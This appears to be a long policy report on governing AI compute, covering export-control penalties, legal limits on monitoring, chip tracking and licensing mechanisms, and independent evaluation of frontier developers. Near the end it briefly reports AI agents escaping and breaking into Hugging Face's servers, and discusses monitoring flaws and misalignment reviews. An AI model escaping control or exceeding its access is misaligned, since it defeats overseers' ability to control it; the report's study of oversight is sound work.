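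Many penalties are smaller. The engineering company Bosch paid half the value of its illegal shipments to Huawei, after reporting them itself and cooperating with investigators. The discount encourages companies to come forward, which BIS needs because it can't inspect everything. But a penalty of 50 would not deter a seller that expected to gain 75, even if BIS caught it every time. (Bosch also had to give up some profits, and other violators can face prison or lose access to American technology.)

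Both cases took years. Applied Materials shipped in 2021 and 2022, and Bosch's shipments began in 2020. If BIS took as long to punish a similar sale of AI chips, the buyer might already be replacing the chips by then.

### The constitutional objection

Better monitoring might solve some of these problems, but in the United States it could violate customers' rights. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, distinguishes between measuring a computing job and looking inside it. The government can probably require a cloud company to report how much processing power a customer used and for how long, but would find it much harder to make the company read the customer's encrypted data.

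The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can become the government's agent if it searches on the government's behalf. Lu compares compute monitoring with cases about images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court decided that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files for such images, because the law required Google to report any it found but not to search for them.

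A law could require cloud companies to examine training data, but the largest providers offer services that keep data encrypted even while chips process it, so the providers can't read it. Lu argues that customers who use these services can reasonably expect privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that encryption does not create that expectation, and the courts have not settled the question. Lu also believes that forcing a company to write decryption software would violate the First Amendment, because it would compel the company to express something against its will.

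The objection applies little to customer checks and compute counting. It is most serious when regulators want to know what a model can do, which is what safety regulators care about most. The 2024 proposal had this weakness because it asked cloud companies to report models with dangerous capabilities without explaining how to recognise them. Making the developer responsible for reporting would avoid much of the difficulty, because the developer would give its test results to the regulator and the cloud company would never have to open the developer's files.

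This objection is weaker against the November rule because the rule concerns data centres abroad and mostly foreign customers. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's home in Mexico from an American search.

### Why governments break their promises

An operator that accepts all these duties still has to trust the government not to change them later. Regulatory commitment is a government's ability to bind itself not to change the rules after others have invested. The problem resembles hold-up between companies, except that the government also writes the law.

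Blackmon and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, modelled it for electricity companies. Suppose a power plant costs 60 to build and 20 to run, and is worth 120 to its customers. The regulator promises to let the company charge 80, which covers its costs and leaves the customers with a gain of 40.

Once the plant exists, the regulator can cut the price to 20. The company has spent the 60 and can't move the plant, so it keeps the plant running, and the customers gain 100. But a company that foresees this won't build, and the customers gain nothing. A regulator that cares only about customers therefore serves them better if it can't break its promise.

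In the 1970s and 1980s, American regulators ruled that electricity companies had spent money unwisely on nuclear plants and refused to let them recover it from customers. An official estimate in 1987 put the total at $2–3 billion, with a rise to $5–6 billion expected. Some of the spending may well have been unwise, which makes it hard to prove that regulators broke a promise to let companies recover their costs.

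Blackmon and Zeckhauser found that the need for more investment has been the main reason regulators keep their promises. In the example, breaking the promise gains the regulator 60 now but loses it 40 on every future plant. If δ is 0.9 and the country needs a new plant only every 20 years, those future losses are worth about 5.5 today, so the regulator breaks its promise. If the country needs one every four years, they are worth about 76, and the regulator keeps it.

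AI chips wear out or become outdated on roughly the shorter schedule, so a government that wants data centres has to keep investors willing to reinvest. The buildings and power connections around the chips are more exposed to a broken promise. Whether the government keeps its promise also depends on how far ahead officials look. A minister who expects to leave office soon and uses a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 would value the same future gains at only 28, and would break the promise.

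This restraint on regulators is weaker still when the investors are abroad. If an American rule ruins a data centre in Malaysia, most of the lost investment is Malaysia's. The United States loses some future chip sales, but may be able to sell those chips elsewhere while they are scarce.

### Laws, contracts and courts

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), by Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller, compares telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines. Levy and Spiller found that quite different systems could attract investment if they had three things in common: limits on what the regulator could decide, barriers to changing the system itself, and an institution, such as a court, that enforced both.

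Countries met these conditions in different ways. Chile wrote a detailed pricing method into law. Britain used a licence that the regulator could amend only with the telephone company's consent or after an inquiry by a separate body. Jamaica's licence guaranteed the company a return of between 17.5 and 20 per cent on its shareholders' money, and the company could ultimately appeal to judges in London. Jamaica's arrangement was rigid and probably expensive for customers, but giving an earlier regulator more discretion had led to disputes that ended in nationalisation.

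In *Regulating Infrastructure* (2003), José Gómez-Ibáñez compares regulation by contract with regulation by discretion. A contract between the government and a company can protect the company's investment, but it can't cover every future change. A regulator with discretion can adapt, but may favour voters at the industry's expense, or the reverse. The case for discretion is unusually strong for AI, because few people in 2020 could have written a sensible 20-year safety contract.

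American export controls provide little of what Levy and Spiller recommend. BIS can issue a rule that takes effect the day it is published, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of its decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. That is useful in a security emergency, but it gives investors very little warning.

### Reversals in American policy

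In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted more than 100 countries into tiers and capped advanced chip imports for many of them. It was due to apply from 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports.

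Many investors welcomed the change. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had complained that the original rule signalled to 120 countries that they could not necessarily rely on American supplies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. But the rule remained law, though unenforced, for another 18 months. By May 2026 BIS had to clarify that one part of the controls, on companies with Chinese headquarters, had applied all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the rule did not cover it.

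The document that introduced the controls on remote access also formally ended the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The new threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million units that the rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence, although the two measure different things. The document also abolished a scheme that would have made it easier for approved data centres to receive chips. Any company that had prepared for approval lost that investment.

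Operators who rented chips to Chinese customers have a stronger complaint. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS now says its 2023 controls already covered a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the capacity, and it encourages violators to report themselves. A company that relied on the earlier advice when it built in Malaysia could therefore be penalised for what it did then and also lose its main customer.

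BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. Operators have to decide by February whether to comply with a rule that a court might later narrow.

The administration restricted direct sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, then announced in December that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Pillsbury reports that the government would take a 25 per cent fee. BIS now considers these sales case by case, and requires independent testing in the United States and proof that the sales won't reduce supplies to American customers. The fee gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that it had previously blocked as a danger.

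Another rule was in force for only six weeks. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them, and on 10 November it suspended the extension for a year. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) links the suspension to trade talks in which China suspended its own limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products.

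The government has singled out Anthropic in some of its decisions. It designated the company a supply-chain risk. It also restricted the company's models during 2026 and later lifted the restrictions.

A temporary restriction can do lasting damage to a company with take-or-pay contracts. Suppose a developer earns 12 a month from a model and owes 10 a month for the machines. If the government blocks the model for four months, the developer loses 48 in revenue and still owes 40. The developer does not recover this money when the government lifts the restriction, and lenders may charge more in case it happens again.

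The designation should also worry anyone who wants governments to have more control over compute for safety reasons. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was a safety limit, and the government used its power to punish the company for keeping it. If a law let officials cut off a developer's computing power for broadly defined security reasons, they could use it to punish developers in the same way.

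### Stability and the freedom to tighten rules

Investors would prefer rules that never became stricter, but a government that promised this could not respond to new evidence of danger. A government can instead make rule changes less costly by controlling when and how they take effect.

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will return 112 if the rules stay the same. Investors think there is an even chance of a new security rule that would cost 30 to meet immediately. The expected return falls to 97, so they don't build. If the operator could make the changes when it next replaced its chips, they might cost only 10. The expected return would then be 107, and the project would go ahead.

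Waiting two years for the next chips would save the operator 20. The wait is reasonable if the rule would prevent 5 a year of expected harm to the public, because the delay then allows 10 of harm. If the rule would prevent 40 a year, the delay allows 80, and the government should act immediately even if some investors lose money.

A government could therefore promise a procedure instead of fixed rules. It might review its safety requirements every two years and phase in ordinary changes as operators replace their chips. It could keep the power to act at once in an emergency, provided that it gives reasons a court can examine and that the order expires after 90 days unless the legislature renews it. It could compensate operators for equipment they had installed to meet the old rule, but not for lost profit from an activity that turned out to be dangerous, because paying for lost profit might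 make governments hesitate to ban the most profitable dangerous activities.

Under this procedure, companies would lobby to have every change treated as ordinary, and a court might lack the expertise to judge an emergency. A legislature could still repeal the whole arrangement, although it would have to do so openly.

Those who invest in safety also need stable regulation. A testing company that builds a secure laboratory because the law requires developers to use one will lose its investment if the government drops the requirement. A cloud company that checks its customers carefully will be at a disadvantage if officials stop enforcing those checks against its competitors.

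Governments may find it as hard to keep promises to enforce rules as promises not to tighten them. When the Treasury complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China. An export agency that answers to the president will always face such pressure. A safety regulator with its own legal duties and budget would be better able to resist it, especially if it had to publish its reasons whenever it suspended a rule.

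## Can chips report on or restrict their own use?

Officials who find violations years late might act sooner if the chips supplied the evidence. Courts and inspectors have most trouble with chips that a company sold legally and somebody then moved abroad. An American court can fine the seller, but it can't send an inspector into a warehouse in China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

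Hardware-enabled mechanisms are chip features that report on use or restrict it. A reporting feature makes violations easier to detect. In the last section's example, the penalty would deter an illegal seller only if the chance of paying it exceeded 37.5 per cent. If location reports raised that chance from 10 to 40 per cent, the existing penalty would be enough to deter the seller. A restricting feature makes a diverted chip less useful, which reduces the gain from diverting it.

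### The main mechanisms

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), and speculative. A companion paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), takes near-term to mean roughly two to three years and R&D to mean five to ten.

| Mechanism | What it could prove or prevent | Readiness in April 2026 |
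|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Proves that a chip is genuine and runs approved software | Near-term with existing commercial features; R&D if it must withstand a hostile state |
| Location check | Proves that a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Near-term in software; R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Workload record | Proves how much computing a chip has done, and perhaps what kind | R&D |
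| Connection limit | Prevents an owner from joining many chips into one large cluster | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on outside networks |
| Expiring licence | Prevents long use of a chip without renewed permission | R&D |
| Remote disabling | Prevents further use of a particular chip or group of chips | R&D technically; speculative politically |

An identity check relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts into each chip. The checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign it. The checker can verify the signature without knowing the key. If the signature also covers a measurement of the chip's basic software, the checker can tell whether anyone has altered that software. A regulator with a register of every chip could then check a particular chip instead of accepting a count of boxes.

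The same exchange can reveal roughly where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a server in Singapore receives the chip's answer after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 1,200 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. It might be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but it can't be in China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need only a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

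Recording workloads is harder. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for calculations, memory traffic and power, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and they are not secure enough to serve as evidence against an unwilling owner. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, but Ansari doubts that circuits so small could protect themselves properly. Another proposal would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the chip. That would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

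Somebody would also have to add up the records from different chips. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 10²¹ operations in a month, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. One chip's total is therefore of little use to a regulator who doesn't know which other chips worked on the same model.

More detailed records could show what the computing was for. Some chips have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't look into. A developer might use it to prove that it ran a named safety test and got a certain result, without handing over the model. According to Ansari, the protected area on Nvidia's H100 could not yet cover work shared among several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In another method, the developer would save copies of the model during training. Inspectors would then rerun a few short stretches of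 training and check that each led from one saved copy to the next.

Connection limits would leave chips fully usable in small groups but slow the links between groups. In one proposal, chips outside an approved group could exchange less than 1 gigabyte a second. Universities and small companies could still do most of their work, while very large training runs would become impractical. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so a limit may not stay effective for long.

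An expiring licence doesn't require the authorities to find the chip. The chip holds a digital licence that has to be renewed periodically. In a scheme that Ansari takes from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence runs out falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. If licences lasted 90 days and a chip had a useful life of four years, a smuggler's customer would get at most 90 days of full use, about 6 per cent of the total, and would pay very little for it. The commercial idea is not new, since Intel has already sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

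Remote disabling usually relies on the same permit, which the authority can refuse to renew for one chip, one owner or a whole country. Some designs also permanently disable a chip if it detects tampering.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Current practice is much more modest. In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional service for monitoring large numbers of its chips, and said that the chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors (hidden means of access). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. The next day, House lawmakers questioned Huang about the company's dealings.

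A small program that the operator installs on each machine sends Nvidia readings on use, temperature, power and faults. The program can't change how the machine works, and Nvidia has published its code so that customers can see what it collects. The service also checks the identity of newer chips every day or on request. The chip signs measurements of its software and settings, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects.

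The location evidence looks weaker. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator assigns machines to groups by location, and the guide describes no separate check of where they are. But Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that the tool could show which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, and BIS would probably need those inspections for firm proof of location.

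Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the end of November, which may be less than half the number in SpaceX's Colossus 1 alone. The new requirement will increase that figure, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to chips that smugglers already hold.

When a chip stops reporting, its owner should be inspected but not punished on that evidence alone, because ordinary faults can also stop reports. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips stop reporting because of faults and 100 because somebody has diverted them. Only one in 11 of the silent chips would then be a diverted one.

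Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalty a neocloud would face, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Nvidia could presumably refuse further orders, a more credible threat while chips are scarce.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon turn part of this into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have reached prohibited places. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

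As of 4 December 2026, the act was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not released the final text and still had to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

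The act may require less than its supporters' speeches suggest. In March, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not make location tracking or remote shut-off compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a security mechanism, which covers software or hardware features and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Eastland describes the version now before Congress as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the department could still require only regular stocktaking.

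Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, and that a year is too long to wait. The department could address both criticisms without another law, because the bill sets only a deadline and leaves the choice of mechanism open.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory makes the industry's objection hard to defend, at least for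 the simpler kinds of monitoring. Infobae reports that CSET concluded in September that having chips signal their location would be the cheapest option.

The act would help the government find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require every advanced chip to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

### How long a new feature takes to spread

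A feature that exists only in new chips provides no protection until customers install them. Suppose the world has 100 AI chips, every new chip has the feature from today, and owners replace 20 of the old ones each year. After two years, 40 per cent of the chips have the feature, and full coverage takes five years.

Suppose instead that the number of chips doubles every year and nobody retires any. After two years there are 400 chips, of which 300 are new, so 75 per cent carry the feature. That share is higher than in the constant fleet, but all 100 old chips are still in use, compared with 60 in the constant fleet. Someone who wants to monitor most of the world's computing would therefore prefer the growing fleet, while someone who worries about how much computing remains unmonitored would prefer the constant one.

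A share of chips also differs from a share of computing power. If each new chip is twice as fast as an old one, the 40 new chips in the constant fleet do as much work as 80 old ones. They then supply 80/140, or 57 per cent, of the fleet's computing power.

Delay matters most when the fleet is growing. If engineers need three years to design the feature, a fleet of 100 chips that doubles each year will grow to 800 chips without it before the first chip with it goes on sale. Ansari cites an estimate that recording workloads on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carry the feature. The total, five and a half to eight years, is longer than the economic life of most chips now in use.

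Fleet Intelligence already has this problem on a small scale. It can monitor Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, but its signed identity checks work only on the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Software can shorten the wait where older chips already have suitable hardware. For example, the H100's protected area could support a location check, which is one reason Ansari rates that mechanism as nearer-term than most.

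The Chip Security Act would also leave a gap, because the March text covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A chip already abroad would be exempt until it moved. The Commerce Department would have a year to act, and if the number of chips abroad doubled in that time, the number shipped without a mechanism could equal the number abroad today.

### Privacy, foreign control and trust

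Any record of what a chip does also reveals something about its owner's business. Fleet Intelligence shows Nvidia how busy a neocloud's machines are, which could help Nvidia when the two next negotiate a price. A mechanism can reveal less, for instance by reporting only a total or a yes-or-no answer, and an independent body rather than the seller could collect the reports. Ansari thinks this can reduce the conflict between confidentiality and verification but not remove it, because a checker with less information can't verify as much.

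A more basic worry for customers outside the United States is that a foreign government could switch off their machines. In the last section's example, a data centre cost 100 and would return 112. An investor who saw more than an 11 per cent chance of a shutdown before the centre earned anything would not build it. A government with an off-switch could also demand concessions from the owner of a finished site in return for the next permit. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones, and notes that international nuclear inspectors work with states' consent and have no power to turn off a reactor.

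The power to permit chips to run could be divided among several governments, but the risk of a selfish shutdown would depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose five governments issue permits and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing one for selfish reasons, independently of the others. If all five must approve, any one of them can stop the chips, and the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If any three approvals are enough, the chips stop only when at least three governments refuse, and the chance of that is about 0.9 per cent. Allies tend to act together, so the real figure under the three-approval rule would be higher. No such arrangement exists yet.

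Buyers may also turn to other suppliers. An American off-switch would give importing countries another reason to buy Chinese chips. The mechanisms also depend on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips. A location report is easier for buyers to accept because it leaves the owner in control of the machine.

The mechanism may contain security flaws. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, and that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). The concern is reasonable, because researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, the protected area in Intel's ordinary processors, and a flaw in an off-switch could stop thousands of machines at once, including those running a hospital's software.

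Supporters can answer that a mechanism need not be secret. Some of the designs Ansari reviews would use published security components that anyone can examine. The argument is also much weaker against a tool that can only read, because an attacker who took it over could steal or falsify information but couldn't use it to turn off the chip. And the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Ansari would accept protection that costs a company more to break than obeying the rule would, and that a state couldn't break without leaving traces inspectors could find.

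All of this depends on who holds the keys. Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the service that verifies them, so an auditor relies partly on a company that earns more when it sells more chips. A government may be no safer, as the US government's treatment of Anthropic suggests. An official who wants to punish a developer today needs an order that somebody else must carry out and a court may delay. If the chips had an off-switch, that official could act in minutes. The law could require a judge's approval, a public record of every refusal and an appeal before a permit runs out, except in emergencies.

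Permits also expire if the office that issues them goes bankrupt, loses its keys or suffers a cyberattack. A 90-day permit gives the office time to recover, whereas a seven-day permit might stop data centres around the world. But a longer permit lets a smuggler's customer use a diverted chip for longer. The contract could set out the supplier's right to cut off a customer and include the independent panel proposed in section four, so that being technically able to switch off a machine does not in itself entitle the supplier to do so.

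### What chips cannot see

A chip that passes its location check in Malaysia may be used remotely by a barred company in Shanghai, so customer checks remain necessary. The total number of operations also doesn't show what a model is for, because training a model to design medicines might take as many operations as training one to design poisons. In cooperative tests, software that looked at power use and network traffic identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time, but it could not determine whether the training was dangerous.

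Much of the risk also arises after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that models gain abilities when people give them tools or let them spend more time on each problem, and that the main legal thresholds count only the computing used in training. A workload record could include later use, but it would still measure only the amount of computing, and the same chips running the same model may help one customer repair a security flaw and another exploit it.

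Hardware could help most with safety by proving that a developer ran the test it claims to have run, and ran it on the model it released. This would be very useful to regulators, who today often have to take the developer's word. But a signed result proves only that the model got a certain score. The signature would be just as valid if the test was badly designed or left out the most dangerous ability.

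## What keeps evaluation facilities open, funded and independent?

A signed result doesn't guarantee that the test was good, so someone outside the company has to design the test, run it and be free to publish an unfavourable result. This outside evaluator depends on the company being tested for most of what it needs.

### What the tested company controls

Testers need adequate access to the model. To find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, they need a version with the safeguards off, but the finished product has them on. Some of the most capable models are never released to the public. In a pilot study in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced models, access to their best internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

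The company also sets the release date. If a full set of tests takes four weeks and the tester gets the model a week before release, the tester has to drop three-quarters of the work or finish after the release. METR thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a more promising way to study misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) than testing each model at its launch. A regular assessment can also cover models that only the company's staff use.

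Testers can rent some of their compute or apply for it through a public programme. But a developer that wants to protect its weights usually insists on running the model on machines it controls, so testers have to pay the developer's prices or ask for a free allowance.

A developer can reasonably demand strict security from people who handle its secrets, but it can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding. A tester's independence therefore depends heavily on who decides what it may publish. Of the resources a tester needs, a developer has the least control over skilled staff, although it can hire them away with salaries that few charities or governments can match.

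Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. Anthropic uses independence to mean that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is achievable, but operational independence is much harder because evaluators can't work without the developer's model.

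### Two government institutes and a charity

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has received about £66 million a year. It can afford its own specialists and doesn't need developers' money. But no statute lets it demand a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Ministers can also redirect its work. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would concentrate on security and crime, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

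The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, started with about $10 million. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute and also tasked it with opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That task may make it awkward for the center to publish evidence that foreign regulators could use.

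METR relies mainly on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding programme. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and credits. It negotiates access separately for each project, and the terms varied widely in 2026.

| Review | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
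|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February–March | Their best internal models and some private information | METR stated whether redactions had removed anything important |
| OpenAI pilot, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | METR published a broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and METR could not disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
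| Anthropic's report on automated research, November | The internal report and extensive private data | Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave the results of the first review. In the OpenAI pilot, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher, who had to use OpenAI's devices on its premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

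### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, part of which concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's assessment of that conclusion, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and METR says it changed no conclusions at the company's request.

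Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for thinking the risk is low. Its models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm unnoticed. Training is unlikely to have produced severe hidden misalignment. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm a misaligned model attempted.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, which may not be true of the next model. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

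Anthropic left some examples out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have formed too favourable a view of the safeguards, and could not have checked METR's reasons for disagreeing.

METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

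*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, so the public could not see all the evidence. An evaluator with better access may have to withhold more, because it sees more secrets. The right to disclose that findings were redacted helps, since readers at least know that something important is missing.

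Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this isn't enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with an agreed standard, but AI evaluators still have to rely heavily on judgement, and others can't develop a standard from evidence they never see. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. Both points are fair, which is a reason to let an outsider review each redaction.

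A reviewer can also leave a public record of a disagreement. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of an earlier Anthropic report together with an updated review that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix set out the differences between the two reviews.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with a good contract needs employees at the AI developer who will explain what the documents leave out. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of that summer's escape, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

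In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He wrote that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

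Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

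OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter describes. OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company.

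OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* found that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but those commentators had not seen the evidence either. Either way, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may now avoid talking to evaluators. A written policy on what staff may share, and through which channel, would protect both employees and the company's secrets.

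### Access rights and licences

The remedies under discussion solve different problems.

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | A developer refuses to provide its model | Finding and paying skilled testers |
| Licensed evaluators | Testers are incompetent or have a conflict of interest | Getting access to the model |
| Evaluators inside the company | Outsiders see too little, too late | The company can usually end the arrangement |
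| Protection for staff | Employees are afraid to speak | Evaluators may be unable to publish what they hear |
| Pooled funding | A tester depends on one developer's money | Deciding who chooses the tester |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to granting a legal right of access. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

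METR or a university can use this right only if the Commission appoints it. The Commission can use the right only to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a developer complies with the law when the developer's documents have not shown this. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not apply to models that developers use only internally, the kind METR studied in its pilot.

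In the United States, the argument has been about who may act as an evaluator. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to undergo regular independent evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

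A register may be little more than a list of names. A licensing authority can examine applicants, reject those with conflicts of interest and remove those who do poor work, but it needs rules that define competence and independence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the draft weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act, partly because it gives the government almost no power to make rules. He still calls the draft "pretty reasonable" in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He prefers its provisions on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, and likes that it would employ auditors continuously.

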